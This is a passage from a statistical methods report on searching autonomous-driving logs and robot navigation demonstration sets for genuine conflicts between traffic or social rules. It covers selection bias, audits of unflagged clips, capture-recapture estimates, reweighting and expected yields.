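| Finds everything | 80 | 120 | 40% |
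| Looks only for crossings and finds 90% | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| Finds 90% of crossings and 25% of waits | 72 | 30 | 71% |
| Finds 25% of each | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The last search misses three-quarters of the episodes and still gets the right answer. The third finds twice as many and gets the ranking backwards. What matters is the ratio between the two detection rates:

apparent odds of crossing = true odds × (share of crossings found ÷ share of waits found)

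Here the true odds are 80 to 120, or 0.67, and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. The apparent odds are therefore 2.4, which correspond to the 71 per cent in the table.

A biased search can still support some comparisons. If the ratio is 3.6 on both wide and narrow streets, the search inflates the odds equally on both, so a searcher can still tell where drivers cross more readily. This comparison isn't possible if the search returns no waits.

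Studies of overtaking often have a sample of this kind. Pérez-Zuriaga, Moll and colleagues (2021), in *Driver Behavior When Overtaking Cyclists Riding in Different Group Configurations*, used bicycles with cameras and laser sensors to record 1,580 overtakings on five stretches of Spanish rural road. They noted whether each driver passed at once or followed the cyclists first, so the sample includes some drivers who waited, but it leaves out those who followed the cyclists and then turned off without passing.

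That design suits its aim of measuring how closely drivers pass, but it is a poor way to measure how willing they are to pass. Pérez-Zuriaga and colleagues recorded the fewest overtakings for groups of ten and attribute this to the difficulty of the manoeuvre. They may be right, but confirming it would require a count of all the drivers who caught up with each group.

Accident researchers have a related problem when their records include only drivers who were in accidents. *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer* (2018) describes studies that use such records to compare drivers who caused an accident with other drivers in accidents. Selecting on an outcome can create statistical associations between its causes, an effect known as collider bias.

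The same thing can happen when a conflict search combines two filters. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, 100 drivers cross a line and 100 brake hard, and the two actions are unrelated, so 10 drivers do both. A search that flags either action returns 190 episodes. In those episodes, only 10 per cent of the drivers who crossed the line also braked hard, but all of those who didn't cross did, because the search would not have flagged them otherwise. Crossing the line therefore appears to prevent hard braking, even though it has no effect on braking.

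### How publishers choose their clips

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo chose the clips in its Open Motion Dataset. Engineers wrote queries such as "agent A changed lanes at time t" and ran them on a collection orders of magnitude larger than the final dataset. They looked for pairs of road users in merges, lane changes, turns, close encounters and high accelerations, along with interactions between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists.

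A driver who swings round a truck could match the lane-change or close-encounter query, but no query is a good match for a driver who stops behind it. Each 20-second clip also has the interaction near its middle, so it includes only about 10 seconds of what came before. For the standard test sets, Ettinger and colleagues favour road users who change speed or direction, which makes a stationary car even less likely to be chosen. These choices suit a dataset for predicting movement, but they make the clips a poor record of how often drivers wait.

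Balancing a dataset also changes how often events appear in it. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a selection of 497,773 clips, 26.7 per cent of a fleet's pool. The selection included every clip with a rare label, so the share with unprotected left turns rose from 4.6 to 17.1 per cent and the share with rain from 3.7 to 13.9 per cent. Anyone who counted conflicts per clip in this selection would overestimate how often they happen on ordinary drives.

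Clips can also be chosen without looking at what the driver did. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) did this by picking 100 clips to match a larger set on country, vehicle type, time of day, season, month and radar type. This method can't directly make drivers who cross more likely to be picked than drivers who wait. But the paper first removed 1,450 of the 153,625 clips because the dataset's labels marked them as unusual reasoning cases. Those clips are under 1 per cent of the total, yet they are where I would expect a rare conflict to turn up.

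Models trained on selected logs can reproduce the distortion. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate video of what happens next, using 100 scenes that ended in a crash. When started half a second before impact, two existing models generated a crash in only 9 and 12 per cent of scenes. Most often, the car slowed or left its intended path. The paper attributes this to training data in which drivers and safety operators nearly always resolve the danger in time.

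Their own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated a crash in 86 per cent of the scenes, and in 8 per cent of similar clips where none occurred. The accident videos probably explain much of the improvement, but its training also gave extra weight to other road users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. If a searcher ran the feasibility test with one of the older models, simulating squeezing past the truck, it might show a safe pass where a collision was certain, and the searcher would mistake a genuine conflict for an apparent one.

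### Waymo's public data and the Phoenix recordings

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared three kinds of behaviour in Waymo's public clips, which show driving from before 2021, with the same behaviours in an outside recording. In January 2023, a helicopter with an 8K camera followed driverless robotaxis around Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler. Before making the comparison, the team measured the error in the positions taken from the helicopter video by timing vehicles past 40 known points on one road.

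| Behaviour | Phoenix sample | Waymo sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi setting off behind a human driver at a green light | 7 | 169 | Phoenix gaps were about 2 seconds, shorter than any in the Waymo sample |
| Stopping behind another vehicle | 38 | 775 | 5 Phoenix stops fell well outside the Waymo pattern; p < 0.0001 for the overall difference |
| Changing lanes between two vehicles | 13 | 200 | Phoenix lane changes differed more from Waymo's than Waymo's did from each other; p = 0.0086 |

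For the stops, Zhang and colleagues sorted every tenth of a second into one of 4,096 bins by speed, gap and speed difference. They calculated how often vehicles in the Waymo clips moved from one bin to another, and used these rates to score the Phoenix stops. The average step from one tenth of a second to the next had a probability of 0.63 in Phoenix and 0.75 in the Waymo clips. Phoenix scored lower partly because the rates were calculated from the Waymo clips.

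The p-values come from a second measure, which lines up two recordings in time and adds up the remaining differences. To estimate how much measurement error had inflated the Phoenix distances, the team added more error, measured how the distances changed and extrapolated back to zero error. They then compared Phoenix–Waymo pairs with Waymo–Waymo pairs. The 29,450 Phoenix–Waymo pairs for stops all came from the same 38 Phoenix stops, so shuffling the pairs as if they were independent observations makes the p-values smaller than they should be.

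The paper concludes that the public dataset contains too few short gaps and sharp decelerations. The direction of this bias is plausible, and data on human drivers give it some support. The second car in a queue set off 2.89 seconds after the first in the Waymo clips, compared with 2.31 seconds in an earlier study of three American junctions.

The cause is less clear, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the two recordings differ in year, city, software and sensors. The main reason seems more likely to be older driving software, or the smoothing that Waymo applies to recorded positions, than Waymo's choice of clips. Its engineers searched for high accelerations and close encounters, which should have produced more sharp braking. The Phoenix sample isn't neutral either, since the team filmed in dry, sunny weather and extracted "information-rich interactions" for analysis.

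The comparison didn't count rule conflicts, but its main lesson for a search is that a dataset can make one rule look better followed than it is. If short gaps are missing from the data, drivers and robotaxis will appear to prioritize following distance over progress more than they really do.

### Selecting on the situation

The best correction is to write a query that describes the situation that forces the choice and leaves out what the driver did.

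Research on yellow lights is a good model. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies the "dilemma zone", the stretch of road where a driver can neither stop comfortably before the line nor clear the junction in time. A car travelling at 15 m/s, with a one-second reaction time and comfortable braking of 3 m/s², needs 15 + 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 52.5 m to stop. If the yellow lasts 3 seconds and the car must travel 15 m past the stop line to clear the junction, it can clear in time at that speed only if it starts within 15 × 3 − 15 = 30 m of the line. A driver who is between 30 and 52.5 m away when the light turns yellow can therefore do neither.

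Wei and colleagues recorded whether drivers stopped or went in 961 approaches to a traffic light in a simulator and 172 in real cars. Their prediction software uses only data from the three seconds before the light changes, when no driver has yet reacted to the change. The conflict is often between stopping and comfort, since many of these cars could have stopped by braking harder. The sampling still suits a conflict search because it includes approaches in the same way whether the driver stopped or went.

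They describe a second definition, under which the zone is wherever between 10 and 90 per cent of drivers stop. A conflict search should avoid definitions like this, because if every driver at a junction stopped, there would be no zone, and the search would miss the evidence that they all ranked the rules the same way.

For the truck scene, the query could match cases where a car approaches a stationary vehicle beside a solid line, with too little room to pass without crossing the line and no red light or queue ahead. Someone then records whether the driver crossed, waited, turned off or did something else.

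This works only if the software recognises the situation equally well whatever the driver does. But a car that passes scans the truck's whole side and measures the gap accurately, while a car that waits may scan only the back doors. Using only the data from before a fixed point, as in the first stage of the human review, removes this difference.

### Auditing what the search rejected

To find out what a search missed, reviewers must look at a random sample of the clips it didn't flag. They should judge these clips the same way they judge the flagged ones.

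Suppose a search leaves a million clips unflagged, and reviewers find no conflicts in a random 1,000 of them. If 3 in every 1,000 unflagged clips contained a conflict, a sample of this size would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the 95 per cent confidence level, the search could therefore have missed up to about 3,000 conflicts. If it had found 50 confirmed conflicts, its recall could be as low as 50 ÷ 3,050, or 1.6 per cent.

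If reviewers overlook 30 per cent of conflicts, as people did with rare targets in the experiment described earlier, the limit rises further, to about 4,300.

Auditors use their time better if they sample the most suspicious clips more heavily. If 20,000 of the unflagged clips show a stationary vehicle beside a solid line, finding no conflicts in a sample of 1,000 of them limits the misses in that group to about 60. The other 980,000 clips still need a separate sample, because conflicts may occur in scenes nobody thought of.

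*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that the sample can't influence who volunteers. It makes sense to draw the audit clips after the search has finished too, so that no one can tune the search on them. The clips can come from the whole log or only from the part the search didn't return.

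Driving research has a large precedent. Ali and colleagues describe about 32,000 randomly chosen stretches of driving from SHRP 2, which people labelled in much the same way as the near-crashes. But these stretches cover routine driving above 5 mph, so a driver stopped behind a truck may have had no chance of selection.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

If a searcher knows the probability with which each episode entered the sample, dividing by that probability restores the balance. Return to the 80 crossings and 120 waits. Suppose the software flagged all of them, but reviewers had time for only half of the flagged crossings and one in twenty of the flagged waits:

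| Choice | Confirmed | Chance of review | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 40 | 1 in 2 | 80 |
| Waited | 6 | 1 in 20 | 120 |

The estimated share of drivers who crossed is 87 per cent without weights and 40 per cent with them. Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because six confirmed waits are compatible with a total of anywhere from about 45 to 260 waits.

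The method needs a record of every selection probability, and none of them can be zero. A list of the queries that a publisher ran is not enough, because it doesn't show how likely a particular wait or crossing was to be included in the data.

Weights can also combine a search with an audit. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, did this for breast-cancer recurrences around Atlanta, using hospital reports as the search and a random sample of 200 patients as the audit. When every member of the population has the same known chance of entering the audit, a simple version of the estimate is

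total = cases found by the search + new cases in the random sample ÷ chance of being sampled

If a search confirms 60 conflicts and a random tenth of the log contains 4 that it missed, the estimated total is 60 + 4 ÷ 0.1 = 100. This works even if the search strongly favors some kinds of conflict, because the random sample accounts for the ones it misses. The range is still wide, roughly 63 to 137, and the formula assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Reviewing a tenth of a large log also takes a lot of time, so this method is most practical within a narrow group of clips, such as those with a blocked lane.

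### Comparing two searches

When a random audit would take too much work, the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many episodes both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals.

Suppose rule scoring leads to 120 confirmed episodes and a search by description leads to 80, with 30 in both sets. The second search found 30 of the first search's 120, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all conflicts, the total is

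120 × 80 ÷ 30 = 320

Together the two searches found 170 different episodes, so about 150 are missing.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists the conditions: the two sources must be independent, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a source, the population must not change, and the researcher must match cases correctly. A recorded log doesn't change, but the other conditions are easy to break. If the two searches cut their clips differently and the researcher fails to match 6 of the 30 shared episodes, the estimate rises to 400.

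Dependence between the two searches is the more serious problem. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* that severe cases of a disease tend to appear in both hospital and death records. Similarly, both searches will probably find a clear crossing in daylight and miss a quiet wait. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low.

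An odds ratio can express the dependence. It is 1 for independent searches and higher if finding an episode with one makes finding it with the other more likely. The number missed is the odds ratio × 90 × 50 ÷ 30, where 90 and 50 are the episodes that only one search found:

| Odds ratio | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 245 |
| 1 | 150 | 320 |
| 2 | 300 | 470 |

The overlap alone can't show which row is right, so Sun and colleagues recommend reporting a range of estimates that covers the plausible levels of dependence. When the two searches look for similar things, 320 is best treated as a low estimate.

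Splitting the episodes by the driver's choice removes one source of dependence, and it also corrects the apparent priority:

| Choice | First search | Second search | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 100 | 60 | 28 | 214 |
| Waited | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |

The same 170 episodes now give an estimated total of 414 instead of 320. Drivers crossed in 78 per cent of the episodes found and in an estimated 52 per cent of all episodes. The 52 per cent figure is fragile because it depends on only two shared waits, and a third would cut the estimate for waits from 200 to 133.

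A third search helps to test for dependence, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. The third should work differently from the others. Safety-driver takeovers would be better than a second set of rule checks because a safety driver may react to something that neither the rules nor the description covers.

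### Losses that no weighting can repair

All these corrections scale up the episodes in the sample, so they can't account for episodes that had no chance of selection. If data cleaning deletes every stationary car before either search runs, the estimate will be 320 whether the cleaning removed 50 waits or 5,000.

The log doesn't include streets where the fleet never drives, drivers who turned off before the recording began, or gestures that no sensor captured, so an audit of the log can't find them. If a fleet drives only on city streets, for example, reweighting those drives can't show how its cars would handle a conflict on a freeway.

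One option is to record more traffic, for example with a drone above a street where double parking is frequent. It would film the drivers who turn off the street as well as those who wait. Without such recordings, researchers should limit their claims to the population they recorded, such as robotaxis on dry city streets, rather than drivers in general.

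## Estimating how many episodes a fleet or demonstration set yields

A rough estimate of how many rule conflicts a log contains can show that the log is too small for the question before a team spends months searching it. The published figures are for difficult scenes or particular manoeuvres, so any estimate for genuine rule conflicts needs at least one assumed rate.

### Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles

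The most detailed figures come from Waymo. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe how the company searched a recent set of driving logs for "long-tail" scenarios, meaning rare and difficult ones:

| Stage | Miles left | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| All logs | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| After automatic selection | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| After human review, which kept 30% | About 2,070 | 0.03% |

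The selection uses 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles such as ambulances, a "spotlight" group of hand-picked scenes, and everything else. For most categories, software checks written criteria against automatic labels for objects, their movements and the map. For the spotlight group, Waymo also used the AI model Gemini to look for particular rare objects. People then reviewed the selected driving and removed anything ordinary.

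None of these steps tests for a rule conflict. A driver who brakes in time for a dog is in a difficult scene but breaks no rule. Some criteria, such as passing a vehicle that blocks the lane, would catch drivers who cross a solid line. A driver who waits behind that vehicle makes no manoeuvre and would probably not qualify. Rule conflicts could therefore be more common than these scenes or much rarer.

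The share of conflicts has to be measured separately. A searcher could put a random sample of 500 scenes that people kept through the feasibility test and the two-stage review. If 25 were genuine conflicts, the share would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 7 per cent.

Waymo's released data allow a first look that takes less work. For 479 segments, raters scored three possible five-second paths, starting each at 10 points. They took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. If the best path scored 10, the rater found no problem with it, so reviewers can leave that segment until last.

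The scores shouldn't count as evidence about priorities, though, because the scoring guide already ranks the violations. Waiting behind a truck would typically lose 1 point for inefficiency, and crossing a solid line would lose 2 for illegality.

Converting miles into episodes requires assuming a speed. At 20 mph, a 20-second clip covers a ninth of a mile, so 2,070 miles would make about 18,600 clips, or one for every 340 miles in the original logs. If 5 per cent of those clips were separate rule conflicts, the original logs would contain one conflict every 6,900 miles, or one every 34,000 miles at 1 per cent.

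Dividing the 4,021 segments in the released dataset by 6.4 million miles would not give a valid yield, because Xu and colleagues describe that mileage as a case study and don't link the segments to it. They also give the dataset's length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last 22 hours, so a yield per hour based on the 12-hour figure could be wrong by almost a factor of two.

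### Rates for related events

In 2017 Cruise, then the self-driving division of General Motors, published manoeuvre counts that appear in GovTech's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*. For every 1,000 miles, its cars passed in the opposing lane 422 times in San Francisco and 17 times in the Phoenix suburbs. Many of these passes were probably lawful, for example across a broken line. But if only one San Francisco pass in 400 was a rule conflict, this manoeuvre alone would produce a conflict about every 950 miles.

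Cruise's chief executive was using the numbers to argue that city testing is worth more than suburban testing, which some rivals relied on. That makes the exact ratio less reliable, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain all of a 25-fold difference.

At the other extreme, Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* reports about 60 run-ins between driverless cars and the San Francisco Fire Department over more than 4 million miles, or fewer than one per 60,000 miles. The cars met fire engines and ambulances far more often than that, and usually behaved better than they did in the reported run-ins.

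These two rates differ by a factor of about 25,000, mostly because one is for a routine manoeuvre and the other is for complaints. The rate of genuine rule conflicts probably falls between them. That range is wide, so it makes sense to calculate the yield at several rates.

### The yield equation

The expected number of confirmed episodes is

yield = miles × genuine conflicts per mile × recall

Recall here is the share of genuine conflicts that survive the whole process, including the search, the feasibility test and the human review. The audits described earlier can estimate it. The table assumes 30 per cent throughout.

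| Log | Miles | 1 conflict per 100,000 miles (assumed) | 1 per 10,000 miles (assumed) | 1 per 1,000 miles (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test fleet (assumed: 10 cars, 10,000 miles each) | 100,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| All California test driving, December 2024 to November 2025 | 9 million | 27 | 270 | 2,700 |
| Waymo's driverless cars, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | 810 | 8,100 | 81,000 |

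The middle rate matches Waymo's funnel if about 3.4 per cent of the selected clips are conflicts. At that rate, a small fleet would find three episodes in 100,000 miles. Three episodes are enough to test the software on, but we could learn almost nothing about priorities from them.

The California row uses the California DMV's total of more than 9 million miles, which excludes private roads, testing in other states and simpler driver-assistance systems. The total also combines companies that don't share their logs, so no single searcher could expect to find all 270 episodes.

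The 271.3 million miles come from Waymo's safety data page. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million through the end of March, and the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At the middle rate, each quarter would add 1,500 confirmed episodes.

Those episodes would mostly show how Waymo's software ranks rules. The 8,100 episodes would be roughly equivalent to repeated samples from one driver, except that the driver changes with each software update. The cars also record many human drivers per mile, so the log may contain more human choices than the table indicates, but the car sees each driver only briefly.

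An average rate can also differ from the rate in every place it covers. Waymo lists 82.4 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 92.1 million in Phoenix. If its cars passed in the opposing lane as often in each place as Cruise's did in 2017, the Bay Area would account for 96 per cent of the two areas' passes with less than half of their miles. This is only an illustration, because Waymo's routes differ from Cruise's and include central Phoenix. The San Francisco logs are still the better place to start a search for blocked lanes.

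### From miles to clips

Search software works through clips, so the workload depends on how many there are. At an assumed average of 20 mph, including stops, each mile makes nine 20-second clips:

| Log | Hours | 20-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Small test fleet | 5,000 | 900,000 |
| California test driving | 450,000 | 81 million |
| Waymo's driverless cars | 13.6 million | 2.4 billion |

At one conflict per 10,000 miles, one clip in 90,000 contains a conflict. A filter that wrongly flags one clip in 1,000 would produce 81,000 false alarms in the California logs, compared with 270 confirmed episodes. Reviewing the false alarms at a minute each would take 1,350 hours.

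For a given mileage, halving the assumed speed doubles the number of clips. A driver who waits five minutes behind a truck adds 15 clips to the log but no miles, so conflicts per hour is a safer measure than conflicts per mile in slow city traffic. Those 15 clips contain only one conflict, so a searcher should count encounters with an obstacle rather than clips.

### How far the count can vary by chance

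Even if the assumed rate is right, the number of episodes will vary. If conflicts happen independently at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A log expected to yield 3 episodes will contain from 0 to 6 about 97 per cent of the time. One expected to yield 270 will usually contain between about 240 and 300.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate a rate from a count. If a small fleet has 3 confirmed episodes in 100,000 miles, its average yield for that distance could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 episodes, a 14-fold range. Waymo uses this method, called the exact Poisson method, to calculate confidence intervals for its crash rates.

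If a search finds nothing in n miles, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, by the same reasoning as in the audit of unflagged clips. For a search that misses some conflicts, the limit is

3 ÷ (n × recall)

If a small fleet finds no conflicts in 100,000 miles at 30 per cent recall, the upper limit on the rate is one conflict per 10,000 miles, so the middle rate in the table is still possible. If the fleet's recall is unknown, finding no conflicts doesn't rule out any rate.

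Waymo reports no crashes causing serious injury in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the upper limit this puts on the crash rate depends on the mileage. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash put the rate below about 0.045 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles, so the limit is 0.35, and the rate could still be above the human benchmark of 0.22.

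### Why a large total can mislead

Priorities concern pairs of rules, and the 14 rules that Helou and colleagues used make 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2). If 270 confirmed episodes were spread evenly across them, each pair would have about three.

They won't be spread evenly. Suppose the second most common pair turns up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The 270 episodes would then divide like this:

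| Pair, by how common it is | Expected episodes |
|---|---|
| 1st | 53 |
| 2nd | 27 |
| 10th | 5 |
| 54th to 91st | Less than 1 each |

Many of the 91 rule pairs, such as a bike-lane rule and a headlight rule, may never conflict. But an empty row looks the same whether the conflict is impossible or just rare.

The choice of rules can make conflicts between one pair far outnumber all the others. Waymo (2023) recorded more than a million vehicle speeds in San Francisco and Phoenix over 10 days and found drivers above the limit in 27 to 47 per cent of observations, depending on the road's limit. These speeding observations are violations, and nearly all the drivers could have slowed down. But if a searcher defines the progress rule as keeping up with surrounding traffic, every driver in a speeding stream has to break one rule or the other. The search could then report millions of "conflicts",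 with hardly any involving solid lines.

To estimate how often drivers choose one rule over another, a searcher needs enough episodes of that particular pair. For a margin of 10 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level, the number is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

A margin of 5 points takes about 384. Comparing wide streets with narrow ones takes a full set for each.

On the assumptions above, getting 96 episodes of the most common pair would take about 16 million miles, which is more than California's test fleets drove in a year. The tenth most common pair would take 163 million miles, so only a fleet of Waymo's size could collect that many episodes from ordinary driving.

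The 96 episodes also have to be independent. If a delivery truck stops at the same kerb every morning, the drivers who meet it face the same lane width and sight lines, and some are the same commuters. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number = episodes ÷ (1 + (episodes per kerb − 1) × similarity)

where similarity is 0 if choices at the same kerb are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With 200 episodes from 10 kerbs and an assumed similarity of 0.2, the effective number is 200 ÷ 4.8, or about 42. Clustering also makes the Poisson ranges too narrow, since one badly placed loading bay can double a month's count.

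### Robot demonstrations

Robot demonstration sets are far smaller than fleet logs, but people and robots share pavements and corridors without lanes or signals, so rules may conflict much more often. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, note that several social norms can apply at once and conflict. A robot that must stay a fixed distance from everyone may be unable to move in a crowd, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In driving terms, its clearance rule conflicts with its progress rule.

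The table assumes one genuine conflict per hour. It also assumes 90 per cent recall, because people can watch all of a set this small.

| Dataset | Hours | Who controlled the movement | Expected episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnan and colleagues | 8.7 | 4 people steering robots with a joystick | 8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 | 13 people walking with sensors on their bodies | 18 |
| Marpally and colleagues | 29.35 | Teams at 8 sites in 5 countries, operating or guiding robots | 26 |
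| Morales and Ferreri | 6.8 | 10 pairs of people in powered chairs | 6 |

All four together would yield 58 episodes, spread over every pair of norms. That is too few to estimate even one choice rate within 10 percentage points, and the assumed episode rate is probably too high.

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) covers 138 trips over 25 miles on and around a Texas campus, labelled with 12 tags for social situations. "With traffic" appears 74 times, while "crossing stationary queue" and "blind corner" appear 6 times each. The tags help to find candidates, but they don't record which norms applied or whether the robot broke one. The queue tag applies only when the robot went through the line of people, so it misses cases where the demonstrator waited or went round. A search for solid-line crossings has the same bias.

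Having only four demonstrators limits these data further. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two of them apart on the same route, and it was right 74 per cent of the time when given 10 seconds of data. People evidently have their own styles, so 50 choices by four people provide much less evidence than 50 independent choices. Two of the four were also the paper's lead authors, who knew what the dataset was for.

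Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) had people wear the sensors while walking about 100 km in public spaces, rather than control a robot remotely, in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*. The recordings are closer to natural behaviour and include more people, although a walker can squeeze through gaps that would stop a robot.

Marpally and colleagues' dataset is the most promising for a conflict search. Its teams chose crowded times and awkward places, such as blind corners and narrow corridors, and every recording includes at least one encounter with a person. This selection raises the yield, but it also means the hourly rate of episodes can't be applied to an ordinary delivery robot. Marpally and colleagues also provide 43.5 hours of overhead tracks of pedestrians making unscripted choices.

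Each site needs its own norms. Marpally and colleagues report that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany and on the left in Singapore and Japan. A rule set written for one country would flag a lot of normal walking in another as violations.

At four of the sites, the robot could also speak. A robot that can ask people to let it through may have a way to keep every norm, which affects the feasibility test. Karnan and colleagues' demonstrators did not explicitly interact with the crowd, so the same blocked corridor could be a genuine conflict in their data but only an apparent one in Marpally and colleagues'.

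The number of samples in a dataset doesn't show how many episodes it will yield. *SocialNav* (2025) introduces a collection of 7 million samples from internet videos, simulations and real robots, but many samples can come from one decision. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) recorded positions ten times a second, which produced 245,608 paired samples from 409 minutes of driving by ten independent pairs of drivers.

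### How instructions remove conflicts

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends giving the people who steer robots explicit and clear instructions. This makes the demonstrations consistent, which is good for training a robot but bad for studying priorities. If the instructions forbid cutting through a queue, a demonstrator who takes the long way round shows only what the instructions were.

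Morales and Ferreri's experiment shows how much a script can fix in advance. They walked each pair through an indoor course, told them where to drive, and asked them to stay side by side and talk. They also matched the drivers in each pair by seniority, because status differences can affect how close people stay to each other. Matching was sensible for their purpose, but it removed any conflict between deferring to a senior colleague and keeping formation. The fixed route also removed the option of going another way.

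One trade-off remained, between staying in formation and getting past obstacles. In half of the runs, the experimenters put cones in the corridor, and drivers gave up the formation to get past them. They kept a formation suitable for conversation about 35 per cent of the time among the cones, compared with about 54 per cent in a clear corridor. But staying together was partly the experimenters' rule, so the result can't show how much two friends would care about it without that rule.

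Scripts can also take the urgency out of a task. A demonstrator who isn't in a hurry loses nothing by waiting for a crowd to clear, so the progress rule has little effect on what they do. Recording people on real errands or setting a deadline would help, although a deadline is another instruction.

For a set of robot-arm demonstrations, the yield is demonstrations × conflicts per demonstration × recall. The script the operators follow can make the conflict rate zero. In the earlier example, a robot must either put a hot pan on bare wood or reach across a person. If every demonstration takes place at an empty table with the mat within reach, that conflict never occurs, however many demonstrations there are. Collectors can also lose conflicts by keeping only successful attempts, because they then delete the informative recording in which an operator stops instead of reaching across someone.

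### More miles, targeted recording or constructed conflicts

Of these options, only more ordinary driving can show how often conflicts happen, but it is a slow way to collect them. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, estimate that driving straight on and regular turns make up about 90 per cent of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. Their own dataset concentrates on road closures, accidents, construction, bad weather and fast overtaking. Its 1,000 scenarios took two years to record, at about ten a week.

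Targeted recording is better for estimating how people choose. With the similarity of 0.2 assumed earlier, recording two drivers at each kerb would take about 115 episodes to match 96 independent ones, while recording 20 at each would take about 460. A team with one camera would therefore do better to move it often between kerbs.

The yield also depends on the choice of target. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of work zones in 17 American cities into 4,244 driving logs, 35.2 hours in total. In some, drivers cross a double yellow line. Most of these crossings are probably only apparent conflicts, because cones or signs in a work zone often direct drivers across the line, and a driver who follows them is using a written exception to the rule.

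Ghosh and colleagues checked the quality of the logs by replaying each recorded drive in a simulator. They treated a low driving score as a likely error in the log or map, since none of the videos showed an incident that was the driver's fault. Only 2,201 logs scored above 90. A driver who deliberately broke a rule could also score low, so a conflict search should include the rejected logs. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that replaying human drives from a set of difficult nuPlan scenes scores only 85, which would fail the same check.

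Constructing conflicts avoids the wait for them to occur on the road. *DriveCombo* contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions built from the driving rules of five countries. A language model helps to split the traffic codes into single rules and labels each one as permitting, requiring or forbidding an action. The software then pairs rules about the same action and counts a pair as a conflict if one rule requires the action and the other forbids it. The language model checks that both rules could apply at the same place and time, and a simulator produces images of the scene.

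The best of the 14 AI models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, answered 44 per cent of the conflict questions correctly without extra training, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions raised the best result among the smaller models to 60 per cent. Thirty human drivers scored above 98 per cent on a sample of questions from each level of difficulty.

Constructed scenes can cover pairs of rules that a fleet would almost never meet. A team can also use them to test its search software by hiding 100 known conflicts in a log and counting how many the software finds, although artificial scenes may be easier to spot than real ones. In a driving simulator, 96 volunteers who each meet the truck once would give 96 independent choices without anyone driving 16 million miles. However, the volunteers would risk no fine or collision, and few would be in a hurry,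 so they might choose differently than they would on the road.

A constructed set can't show how often a conflict occurs, because its designers decide how many scenes to make. DriveCombo can't show how drivers rank rules either, since an official order of priority determines the correct answers. The 98 per cent score shows that drivers can work out what they are supposed to do, but it doesn't show what they do on the road, for example after four minutes behind a truck.

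Its method of pairing rules also misses the truck scene. "Keep moving" and "don't cross the solid line" concern different actions, so the software would never pair them.
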